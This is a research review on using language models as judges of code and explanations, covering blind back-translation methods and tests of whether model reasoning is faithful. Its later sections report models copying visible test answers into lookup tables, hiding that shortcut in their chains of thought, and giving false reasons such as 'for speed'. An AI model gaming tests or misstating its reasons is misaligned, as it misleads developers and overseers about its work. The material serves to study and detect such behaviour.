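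The longer prompt barely improved the detection of faulty code, with false acceptances at 0.8 per cent compared with 1.0 per cent for verdicts alone. But when a judge using it correctly rejected a faulty program, the judge's fix passed the tests 93.1 per cent of the time. Farrag estimates that for every 100 programs, of which ten are faulty, the longer prompt adds about two false rejections and produces about nine working fixes. This is probably a good trade if a developer reads the review, but not if an automated system uses only the verdict.

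### Reasons that contradict the verdict

A judge's reasons may also contradict its verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare reasons with verdicts, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions in its own reviews, and 93 per cent of these were rejections with reasons that favoured the code. It found 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's reviews, and 88 per cent of these were acceptances with reasons that described a defect. The two open-weight models had 98 and 158 contradictions, and most of these were also acceptances with reasons that criticised the code.

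Each model reviewed about 1,470 programs with each of two prompts, so the contradictions occurred in roughly 2 to 5 per cent of these four models' reviews. They are uncommon, but a system that stores only the verdict would hide them. An acceptance that contradicts the stated reasons is especially wasteful, because the judge may have found the fault and still passed the code.

A model can correctly reject faulty code but misdiagnose the fault, although the two studies differ on how often this happens. In the original study, GPT-4o described the right symptom for 98.2 per cent of the faulty HumanEval programs it rejected, but named the right type of bug for only 59.1 per cent. In the replication, model judges found that 99.5 per cent of explanations identified the planted defect. A reviewer can point to the faulty line without using the benchmark's name for that kind of fault, so the 59.1 per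 cent figure probably makes the diagnoses look worse than they were.

### Agreement with people on summaries

There is usually no test to check a judge's score for a code summary, so researchers compare its scores with people's. For *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, nine people rated 1,163 summaries, with three ratings per summary. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

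| Quality | People with each other, Java / Python | GPT-4-turbo with people, Java / Python |
|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.63 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.36 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.44 |

GPT-4-turbo came fairly close to human agreement on content adequacy in Python, and it did not favour its own summaries. GPT-3.5 reached only 0.18 and 0.17 on content adequacy. Three smaller CodeLlama models showed no agreement with people on it, and two of them gave almost every summary a 4 out of 5.

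Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, found much weaker agreement. Two people gave each of 150 summaries an overall score, and their scores correlated at 0.74. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.23, and the best method that asked a model for a score reached 0.26. ROUGE-L did better, at 0.47, although it had almost no relationship with human ratings on ReFEree's Python benchmark.

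The difference probably comes partly from what the raters wanted. Content adequacy measures whether a summary includes everything a reader could infer from the code, so extra detail helps. Wang and colleagues' raters wanted a short account of the main function, but many of the models went through the code step by step. One summary took several paragraphs to describe a Java method's variables, error logging and debug output, where the researchers suggest one sentence would have been enough. GPT-4o gave it 5 out of 5 for readability, for consistency with the code and overall, while the human average was 2.75.

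They attribute this score to *verbosity bias*, a preference for longer text. One example can't show how strong the bias is, and the weak correlation could have other causes. Moon and colleagues provide more direct evidence that length matters, though for code rather than prose. When they added eight unused functions to wrong Python programs, Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 36.5 to about 53 per cent.

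Asking a model to pick the better of two summaries does not solve the problem. GPT-4o agreed with people 25 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random among "first", "second" and "tie". It gave consistent answers for only 16 per cent of pairs when the order of the summaries was swapped.

### Grading the code before showing the prose

The most direct protection is to grade the code before the judge sees the explanation. In the first call, the judge receives the request and the code without comments, and its verdict on the code is final. In a second, separate call, it receives the code and the explanation and decides only whether the explanation is accurate and complete.

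Keeping the calls separate is important because a judge that has worked out its own answer can still change that answer after reading a persuasive explanation. Cai and colleagues tried having judges solve the question first and also tried warning them to be cautious, but both gave limited protection that varied between models. Fixing the verdict on the code before the judge sees the explanation should be safer, though this is an inference from their results, since they did not test two-step grading on code.

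Even without comments, code contains some prose, since a name like `clean_prices` suggests what the function does. Replacing the names can also bias the verdict, because random names made the judges in Moon and colleagues' study more likely to accept code. In two-step grading, the second verdict can still be swayed because the judge has to read the explanation to grade it. Checking one claim at a time, roughly as ReFEree's method does, might reduce the influence of the text as a whole. A judge can also be wrong with no prose to mislead it, as when GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong Java functions in one test.

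### Requiring evidence for each claim

Jin and Chen recommend that a judge that rejects code quote the requirement the code breaks and give an input on which it fails. The same rule could apply to explanations. A judge that calls a claim about `clean_prices` false could supply an input such as `[0, 5]` and have the code run on it.

Without such a run, the evidence is only more prose from the judge. In Farrag's audited results, asking for an explanation without a fix raised false rejections by 3.4 points. When Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases before giving its verdict, the average effect of the surface features fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. Gemini's accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent.

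Execution helps more when its results can override the judge's verdict. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both a program the judge has rejected and the judge's proposed fix. If the two behave identically, or the fix fails where the original passes, the filter reverses the rejection. On HumanEval, this cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8 to 16.3 per cent. In the replication, which had fewer false rejections to remove, the rate across the Python benchmarks fell from 12.5 to 8.6 per cent. False acceptances rose from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

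The judge also has to run the submitted program. Farrag let a coding agent execute code while reviewing 300 HumanEval programs. The agent issued commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the submitted program as written only once. It caught every faulty program but also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. A separate program that runs each proposed counterexample on the submitted code would avoid testing the agent's fix by mistake.

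Changing the prompt is easier than running code, but the evidence for it is weaker. In their first study, Jin and Chen had judges describe the requirement and the code separately, then compare the two descriptions. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct HumanEval programs rose from 52.4 to 85.4 per cent. But every program in that study was correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100 per cent.

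### Testing the judge on matched pairs

Neither of these remedies shows how much prose sways a particular judge. To measure that, one can keep the code fixed and change only the explanation, as Cai and colleagues did with their visual questions. For a request to return the ten lowest prices above zero, a small test set might be:

| Filter in the code | Explanation | Right verdict on the code | Right verdict on the explanation |
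|---|---|---|---|
| `p > 0` | None | Accept | Not applicable |
| `p > 0` | "Keeps only prices above zero" | Accept | True |
| `p > 0` | "Filters out only negative prices" | Accept | False |
| `p >= 0` | None | Reject | Not applicable |
| `p >= 0` | "Keeps only prices above zero" | Reject | False |
| `p >= 0` | "Filters out only negative prices" | Reject | True |

When the same code is paired with different explanations, a judge's verdict on the code should stay the same, while its verdict on the explanation should change. Both need testing, because a judge that ignored the prose would pass the test on code but be useless for evaluating explanations. The test set also needs both correct and faulty code, because if all the code were correct, a judge that had become more lenient would seem to have improved.

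Some verdicts will change by chance, even when the input is the same. In Farrag's data, 3,341 requests happened to be answered twice by the same judge, and the verdict differed in 2.6 per cent of them. A test should therefore repeat some items unchanged to measure this background rate, and count only the changes beyond it. Adding irrelevant text to other items, as Cai and colleagues did, helps to separate the effect of a persuasive explanation from that of any extra text.

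Matched pairs measure the bias but do not remove it. Raising the pass mark for every submission would not remove it either, because some explanations are more persuasive than others. The judge would still favour code with a convincing explanation and would reject more correct code that has none. A higher pass mark could offset the judge's leniency if all submissions came with similar prose.

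## Does it help to describe the code again without seeing the explanation?

It has helped in tests on formal specifications, mostly by reducing false alarms, but there is little evidence on ordinary code. One model, the *describer*, reads only the code and describes it in plain language, so that the original explanation doesn't influence its reading. Another model, the judge, compares this description with the original explanation. In these tests, the benefit was small when the judge was a strong model.

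Suppose the explanation of `clean_prices` is "Removes negative prices, sorts the others in ascending order and returns at most the first ten." A describer that sees only the function might write "Returns up to ten of the prices above zero, lowest first." The judge can then see that the two descriptions differ on whether a price of zero is kept, without having to work out what the code does. If the describer had seen the explanation first, it might have repeated "removes negative prices", and the judge would have found no conflict.

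Researchers call the describer's step *back-translation* when it turns formal notation back into ordinary language. The step is *blind* if the describer can't see the original text.

### How claimcheck works

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested the method on requirements and formal specifications. A requirement states in ordinary language what a program should do. A verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the requirement.

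For example, the requirement might be to sort a list, while the specification is only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required that the output contain the same items as the input.

In claimcheck, the specification is the artefact and the requirement takes the place of the explanation. One of its examples is a Dafny function, `remove_front`, which should remove the first element of an array and return the rest. The specification requires a non-empty array and has this condition on the result `c`:

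```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The range on the left starts at the first element and stops just before the last. For the array [7, 8, 9], the specification therefore demands [7, 8], when the right answer is [8, 9]. A program that removes the last element would pass the verifier. claimcheck finds the mistake in two steps:

1. The describer, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the specification without the requirement. It writes that the result contains "all elements except the last one".
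2. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the requirement and this description, but not the specification. It rejects the pair because the requirement removes the first element and the description removes the last.

### Edits that preserve the meaning

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. Of these, 362 are in Dafny and come from textbook-style programs. The others are competition mathematics problems in Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656), three systems for writing and checking proofs.

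Researchers usually create unfaithful pairs by editing faithful ones, for instance by changing a number or negating a statement. The faithful pairs stay unedited, so a judge could score well by spotting signs of editing without understanding the statement. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues added 1,029 *meaning-preserving controls*, in which they reworded the formal statement but kept its meaning. Some controls add a double negation or the words "and true", and others merge two Dafny conditions into one. For `clean_prices`, a similar edit would replace `p > 0` with `0 < p`.

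The controls make up more than half of the 1,854 faithful pairs, so a judge that rejected everything with signs of editing would do badly. In Dafny and Lean, the researchers kept a rewrite only if the software proved it equivalent to the original. In Isabelle and Rocq, they made the rewrites using rules of logic that hold for any statement. All 182 unfaithful Dafny specifications still pass the verifier, so a proof alone would not expose any of them.

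### Results in four languages

*Macro recall* is the average of the share of faithful pairs that a judge accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs that it rejects. A judge that accepted every pair would score 50 per cent.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Direct judge with guidance | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
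| claimcheck, judge also sees the specification | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

A direct judge reads the requirement and the specification together. The guided version gets the same list of harmless rewrites and common faults as claimcheck's judge, so the second row is the fairer comparison. claimcheck beat the guided judge by 4.2 to 6.0 points, and the difference was statistically significant in every language.

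Most of the gain came from accepting more faithful pairs. This is a little surprising, because Amster and colleagues hid the requirement to stop models from agreeing too readily, and a judge that agrees too readily should mainly miss faults. On Lean, the published rates imply that the guided judge raised about 186 false alarms on 631 faithful pairs and missed about 27 of the 665 unfaithful ones. On the same pairs, claimcheck raised about 80 false alarms but missed about 77 unfaithful pairs. Someone who must not miss a fault might therefore prefer the guided judge on Lean. On Dafny, claimcheck both raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer unfaithful pairs.

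However, seeing the requirement did bias the describer. When the describer could read it, claimcheck's rejection rate for unfaithful pairs fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, and its macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

Three other experiments tested the rest of the design:

- **Showing the judge the specification** as well as the description lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The judge rejected more faithful pairs, even though it had more information.
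- **Removing the description** from that version, so that the judge compared the requirement directly with the specification, cost another 2.8 to 6.0 points.
- **Leaving some harmless rewrites out of the guidance** changed the score by at most 0.8 points, so the list was not simply giving away the answers for those controls.

### The effect of a stronger judge

Amster and colleagues also tried other judges in the version where the judge sees both the description and the specification. The table gives macro recall averaged over the four languages.

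| Judge | Direct | Direct with guidance | With a blind description |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 65% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 75% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 95% | 95% |

The description helped weak judges a great deal. With Gemini, the strongest judge, scores with the description were within a point of the guided direct judge's in every language. The description might have helped Gemini more if the specification had been hidden, as it did with Claude Sonnet, but the experiment did not test this. Choosing a better judge mattered more than adding a description, since Gemini with guidance and no description scored higher in all four languages than Claude Sonnet did with the full claimcheck method.

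The benchmark may also be too easy to show differences between strong methods. Plain negations of the original, the easiest faults to catch, make up 92 per cent of the unfaithful statements in Isabelle and 83 per cent in Rocq.

### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares a program's code, its docstring and its *annotations*, which are formal conditions that must hold before and after the code runs. Each of these three parts must be precise enough to determine one output for every input. A program has to pass all six of Clover's checks. In five of them, GPT-4 rebuilds one part from another without seeing the original.

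| Check | How it works | Correct programs passed, one attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code against annotations | Dafny proves that the code satisfies the annotations | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Annotations to code | New code must give the same outputs on five inputs | 53 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Annotations to docstring | GPT-4 compares the new docstring with the original | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
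| Docstring to annotations | Dafny must prove the new annotations equivalent to the original ones | 51 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Docstring to code | New code must give the same outputs on five inputs | 49 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Code to docstring | GPT-4 compares the new docstring with the original | 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

For example, the function `maxArray` returns the largest element of an array. Its annotations require the result to be at least as large as every element and to appear in the array. If someone deleted the second condition, Dafny would still prove the code correct. But annotations rebuilt from the docstring would probably include that condition, so Dafny could not prove them equivalent to the weakened ones.

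The test collection, CloverBench, had 60 correct textbook-style programs and four faulty variants of each. Clover accepted 45 of the correct programs when each check had one attempt, and 52 when each check had ten attempts and needed only one success. It accepted none of the 240 faulty variants in either case. Sun and colleagues had designed the variants to pass Dafny's proof, so the verifier alone would have accepted them all.

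Clover also worked on programs that other researchers had written. Of 33 suitable programs, it accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected nine, six of them faulty. On CloverBench, it rejected correct programs mainly because GPT-4 made Dafny syntax errors, so it would probably accept more of them with a newer model.

### What a third part adds

Annotations can be compared exactly, unlike docstrings. Sun and colleagues found that when GPT-4 compared two docstrings, it often missed additions and omissions unless the texts contradicted each other. If GPT-4 instead turns the docstring into annotations, Dafny can check whether they are logically equivalent to the original annotations.

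In 60 of the faulty variants, the code and annotations were wrong in the same way, but the docstring was right. With one attempt, describing the code again exposed 43 of these variants, and rebuilding the code from the docstring exposed 58. Rebuilding the annotations from the docstring exposed all 60.

Some rejections may have been right for the wrong reason. In another group of 60, the researchers had weakened the docstring and the annotations to match each other. The docstring-to-annotations check still rejected 44, even though those two parts matched. GPT-4 had probably failed to rebuild the annotations correctly. With ten attempts, the number of rejections fell to 30.

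Adding a third part doesn't help when all three contain the same mistake. Suppose a user asks for prices above zero, but the model misreads this as zero or above. It writes code with `p >= 0`, a docstring that begins "removes negative prices" and annotations that allow zeros. All six checks could then pass even though the program is wrong.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can't detect this kind of error. Their benchmark leaves out cases in which all three parts change together, so the absence of false acceptances doesn't measure this risk. In a separate experiment, GPT-4 had 20 attempts per problem to write both code and annotations from a docstring, and it succeeded at least once on 41 of 60 problems. Clover accepted a correct result for 39 of these 41 and accepted no incorrect results. But people had written the docstrings and checked them by hand, so one of the three parts was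 correct from the start. A model that writes all three parts is more likely to repeat one misunderstanding in each.

### Comparing clauses in both directions

A judge might miss fewer omissions if it matched the texts clause by clause. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that does this for Java assertions. A model describes the assertion in ordinary language, and a judge checks that every clause of the original text has a counterpart in the description, and vice versa.

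The same comparison could distinguish false claims in an explanation of code from omissions. A clause found only in the explanation may be false, while one found only in the blind description may be something the explanation left out. If the explanation of `clean_prices` is "Removes prices of zero or below and returns the rest in ascending order", it has no counterpart to the description's phrase "up to ten", so it may have omitted that limit.

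In one of Monty's examples, a Java method inserts an element into a list. The original text says that if the index is valid, the new element will be at that index afterwards. One candidate assertion covers only indexes below the list's old length, so it leaves out insertion at the end, where the index equals that length. The description of the assertion contains the words "less than the list size", which reveal the gap. Monty's judge scores each comparison eight times, from -1 for a complete conflict to 1 for a perfect match, and averages the scores. This candidate got 0.525, below the cut-off of 0.6.

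Liu and colleagues measured how well several methods separated correct assertions from incorrect ones. The table gives the ROC-AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | All tasks | Texts written by a person | Tasks with faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 0.622 | 0.559 | 0.571 |
| Plain back-translation | 0.610 | 0.596 | 0.464 |
| Clause by clause, no context | 0.618 | 0.636 | 0.600 |
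| Clause by clause, with context | 0.659 | 0.664 | 0.510 |

Context here means information about the method, such as its parameters and documentation. The direct judge also had context, so the fair comparison is between 0.659 and 0.622. The clause-by-clause method had no overall advantage without context, and even its best result is modest. With context, it was close to guessing on the tasks with faulty code, but there were only 20 such tasks.

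### When back-translation did worse

In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that back-translation did clearly worse than a direct judge. They used DeepSeek-V3 to check Lean versions of problems from China's university entrance exam and compared its verdicts with human labels.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
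| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

LeanScorer, the paper's own method, lists a problem's conditions and conclusions and compares each one with the formal statement. It rejects the statement if it finds any major inconsistency.

The figures appear to treat faithful statements as the positive class. If so, for every 100 faithful statements, the direct judge would have accepted all 100 and about 37 unfaithful ones, while back-translation would have accepted 50 faithful statements and about 4 unfaithful ones. Back-translation lost because it rejected too many faithful statements, even though it let fewer errors through.

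The result also depends on the choice of score, because F1 gives no direct credit for rejecting unfaithful statements. On macro recall, the measure used for claimcheck, back-translation would have won if the sample had fewer than about 66 unfaithful statements for every 100 faithful ones.

The strictness may come from oversensitivity to wording, which Liu and colleagues saw when they asked models whether a back-translation was equivalent to the original. claimcheck's guidance about harmless rewrites may have reduced this problem.

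The two methods can also have similar overall error rates but disagree about individual statements. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on three collections of Lean statements from mathematics texts. In one collection, the direct judge found that 42 per cent of the statements differed from the source, and back-translation found 40 per cent. The figures were 25 and 26 per cent in another collection, and 18 and 19 per cent in the third. Yet the methods agreed on only 72.6 to 78.4 per cent of individual statements (a kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.4).

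Two of the researchers checked 20 of the direct judge's verdicts and agreed with 18. Both errors were false alarms. The researchers did not check the back-translation verdicts in the same way, so the study can't show which method was right when the two methods disagreed.

### How far the results apply to ordinary code

The closest evidence comes from Clover's code-to-docstring check, in which GPT-4 describes a program without seeing its docstring. With one attempt, the check passed 58 of the 60 correct docstrings and rejected 57 of the 60 that Sun and colleagues had altered. These are good results, but the programs were short and the correct docstrings were all unaltered. They also didn't compare the check with a direct judge, which might have done equally well.

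Direct judges can do very badly on ordinary code. In *MintEval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether programs followed instructions for a trading strategy. It approved all 175 faulty programs it judged, which ran normally but did not trade as instructed. It rejected all seven programs that the researchers had paired with the wrong instructions, so it could recognise a completely different strategy. A blind description might have revealed the subtler faults, but these results don't show whether it would.

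Jin and Chen came closer to a direct test by prompting a judge to describe the requirement and the code separately before comparing them. Across three models and three benchmarks, acceptance of correct programs rose in seven of the nine combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in one. The large gain for GPT-4o on HumanEval was not typical. The judge was not blind to the requirement when it described the code, because both were in the same prompt. The study also included no faulty programs.

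*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) also checks docstrings, but it does so by rebuilding the code from them, so it belongs with the round-trip methods.

The results for specifications may not carry over to code. A specification states a condition directly, while a describer reading code has to work out the behaviour from the steps. It can get this wrong even if it never sees the explanation, as the model in Khatib's experiment often did with altered programs. The describer and whoever wrote the original explanation could also independently make the same wrong guess, for instance from the function's name. Hiding the name, as Clover does, removes one such clue. Using models from different families may also help, though they can still make the same mistake.

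A specification should capture the whole requirement, but a good explanation of code can leave out minor behaviour. A strict comparison with a blind description would therefore flag harmless omissions unless the judge knew which behaviours were important. The specifications in claimcheck's benchmark were also short enough to take in at once, unlike many pull requests.

A fair test on ordinary code would give the direct judge the same guidance as the judge that reads the blind description. It would also include harmless rewrites of both the code and the explanation. It would count false alarms and missed errors separately, because claimcheck reduced one and increased the other on Lean.

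## Does the explanation say why the model wrote the code that way?

An explanation can describe code perfectly and still give a false reason for it. Suppose the request for `clean_prices` includes two of the tests that the function must pass, and the model writes this:

```python
def clean_prices(prices):
    answers = {
        (4, 0, -2, 9, 1): [1, 4, 9],
        (5, -1, 3): [3, 5],
    }
    return answers.get(tuple(prices), [])
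```

This is a *lookup table*, a stored list of inputs with their answers. The model's explanation reads: "Looks up the answers for two known lists and returns an empty list for any other. I used a lookup table for speed." The description of the code is accurate and complete, and both tests pass, but the model used a table because it had seen the test answers. Timing the function would still seem to support the stated reason, because looking up an answer is fast.

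The reason a model wrote code a certain way affects what a developer should expect from it on the next request. A model that was optimizing for speed might write another fast, correct function, while one that copies test answers will probably write another function that fails on new inputs.

Reasoning faithfulness is harder to measure than descriptive accuracy because there is no agreed record of a model's reasons. Evaluators can check a description of the code by running the code, and they can check a report of the work against logged commands and files. Researchers with full access to a model can save every number it computes, but they have no settled way to translate those numbers into a reason such as "for speed".

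Many models also write a *chain of thought*, working text that comes before the answer. This text is another explanation rather than a record of why the model wrote the code that way, and it can also be false or incomplete.

### A model that copied the test answers

An experiment published in May 2026 produced lookup tables much like the one above. Researchers used *reinforcement learning* to train Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to repair faulty programs. In this method, a model makes several attempts at a task and training favours the attempts that earn a higher reward. The reward depended only on tests that the model could see. The published example included eight of these tests and an instruction not to copy the test inputs into a lookup table, but the model learned to do so anyway. Its programs eventually passed nearly all the visible tests, but they passed hidden tests only about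 32 per cent of the time.

After ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never revealed the table. In the published example, it listed cases that the faulty program supposedly didn't handle and proposed a general method for comparing two grids, but the answer that followed was a table of the eight test inputs.

The researchers also tried four modified training methods. A model can get its answer directly from the request or work it out through the chain of thought, and each modification was meant to make the model rely less on the direct route.

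| Training method | Change during training | Lookup table visible in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None | Almost never |
| Gradient Mask | Blocks the learning signal that runs from the answer straight to the request | Almost never |
| Update Mask | Hides the request from the answer while the model learns | Much more often |
| FACT | Distorts the model's representation of the request | Much more often |
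| CoT Gradient | Lets the model learn only through the chain of thought | Most often, and in nearly all cases according to a model judge |

A version of the model three times as large showed the same pattern. Programs from all five methods scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests and about 32 per cent on the hidden ones, so no method produced better programs. However, a person who read the chain of thought could see the trick more often.

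The main measure counted a table as revealed if lookup code appeared in the chain of thought, even if the model never gave its real reason for using one. In the published example, the three more open models listed ordinary faults and then introduced the table as a "corrected version", so the stated reason was still false. A model judge that looked for an explicit account of the shortcut gave similar results, which suggests that the improvement does not come only from matching text. But even an explicit account would mostly describe the code in advance, without explaining why the model wrote it that way.

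The cause was unusually clear in this experiment because the researchers had chosen the reward, and a table of the exact test inputs has few innocent explanations. Most reasons are not visible in the code. For example, `valid[:10]` doesn't show whether the model chose ten for readability or copied it from an example.

### Agreement between reasoning and code

Two studies from 2025 examined the quality of chains of thought in code generation. In one, *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,023 pieces of code, each with the reasoning that preceded it. Three models, all now out of date, wrote the code for 230 Python functions and 111 feature requests in real projects. Of these pieces, 813 failed their tests.

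Human reviewers compared the reasoning with the request, a reference solution and the test results. In 18.5 per cent of the samples with correct reasoning, the code was still wrong, mainly because the model had not followed its own steps. Of the 210 samples whose code passed, 25 (11.9 per cent) had an error in the reasoning. For example, a model might plan to keep prices of zero but then write `p > 0`, which excludes them and happens to be what the user wanted.

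Zhang and colleagues attributed 53.6 per cent of the problems with reasoning to the request rather than the model. The request was often unclear or lacked information about the rest of the project.

Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had 21 people rate the reasoning of six models on 100 Python tasks for efficiency, logic and completeness. Incompleteness was the most common problem (44.5 per cent), mostly because the reasoning missed edge cases (32.17 per cent), such as an empty list. More complete reasoning was weakly associated with fewer failures, with a correlation of -0.22 on hard tasks and -0.10 on the others.

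These studies measure whether the reasoning is sound and whether the code agrees with it, but not what caused the model to write that code. If the plan describes one thing and the code does another, something besides the plan must have influenced the code. Agreement is less informative, because a model could settle on a solution from the start and then write a sensible plan that leads to it. Xue and colleagues also asked every model to set out its reasoning in numbered steps, so the raters may have read a tidier account than the models would otherwise have produced.

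In part of the same study, Xue and colleagues came closer to testing causes by shortening the reasoning on tasks that the models had already solved. Removing 10 to 30 per cent of the steps often made no difference on standard tasks but clearly harmed results on hard ones. Some of the steps on standard tasks were therefore not needed for the result, although they may still have been accurate.

### Changing the input or the reasoning

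A more direct test is to change the request and check whether the explanation accounts for the effect. For the lookup table, a researcher could alter the visible test answers. If the entries in the table change to match, the model was copying the tests. Another option is to remove the tests. If the model then writes an ordinary function, the presence of the tests explains the table better than speed does. Each version of the request needs several runs, because a model can write different code from the same request.

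Researchers have mostly applied this idea to multiple-choice questions. They add a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A, and look for cases in which the model switches to A. They count the chain of thought as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both rates were considerably lower on harder questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high reward. Like the model with the lookup tables, these models learned to exploit the loophole and in most cases almost never mentioned it in their chains of thought.

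In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations, which leave out the hint, with unfaithful ones, which invent a different reason. For some models, other metrics rated more than half of the flagged explanations as faithful. When models were allowed to generate more text, they mentioned the hint more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. The objection to calling these explanations unfaithful is fair, but an omission can still mislead. For example, "I used a lookup table" can be true without telling the reader that the answers were copied.

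Hints are also a weaker test for newer models, which follow them less often. Mayne and colleagues, whose own metric appears below, overstate this when they say that the method no longer works on the most capable models. In a later replication, all thirty models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and models in the GPT-5.6 family, still followed some incorrect hints. The replication's measured rates depended heavily on which model judged the explanations.

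Another kind of test changes the chain of thought but keeps the request the same. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes cutting the chain of thought short or adding mistakes to it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on that text. Models varied greatly from task to task in how much they relied on it. The test can't assess a summary that the model writes after the code, because the summary can't have affected the code.

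The researchers behind the lookup-table experiment combined the two kinds of change in an arithmetic task. The request contained a hint at the answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time during training. They changed the hinted number either in the request or in the chain of thought and measured how far each change shifted the model's probabilities for its answer. With *C* as the shift from changing the chain of thought and *P* as the shift from changing the request, the balance is

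(*C* - *P*) / (*C* + *P*)

A balance of 1 means only the chain of thought affected the answer, and -1 means only the request did. Under ordinary training, the balance became increasingly negative, so the model was taking the hint directly from the request. The balance stayed near or above zero under three of the four modified methods.

### Predicting what the model will do

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from a different idea. If an explanation gives a model's real criteria, it should help an observer predict what the model will do with a slightly different input. Their test has four steps:

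1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question from the same dataset, with at most two details changed.
3. Another model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the new question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each guess was right.

*Normalized Simulatability Gain*, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

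NSG = (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so NSG is 0.3. A value of 1 means perfect prediction with explanations, 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative value means they mislead the predictor.

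Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictors. The questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave a company, came from datasets on health, business and ethics. None involved code. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. The result also held when the predictors received the chain of thought instead of the explanation meant for users.

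Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and said it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle could not have decided both cases.

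Inconsistent behaviour does not explain most of the remaining gap. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 91.0 per cent, while predictors given the real explanations reached 34.9 per cent. The explanations left out much of what the model would reliably do, or at least the predictors couldn't find it there.

An explanation might also help simply because it is plausible. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

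| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations improved prediction more than other models' explanations did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations produced 88 to 95 per cent as much improvement, so most of the predictive value came from information that another model could supply without access to the original model's reasoning. The models may share many of their criteria, since the comparison used only cases in which they had agreed.

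NSG would need some adaptation for code because it requires answers that are easy to compare, and Mayne and colleagues say that extending it to free text is an open problem. The predictor could instead guess a single feature of the new code, such as whether it contains a lookup table or how many prices it returns. A predictor that believed the explanation "ten keeps the list readable" would expect the limit to stay at ten when an example in the request changed to twenty.

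### Testing the metrics on edited models

All these metrics need checking against cases where the true reason is known, and training can create such cases. *Do models say what they learn?* trained a model to decide loan applications based on a particular attribute of the applicant, and that attribute rarely appeared in the model's reasoning.

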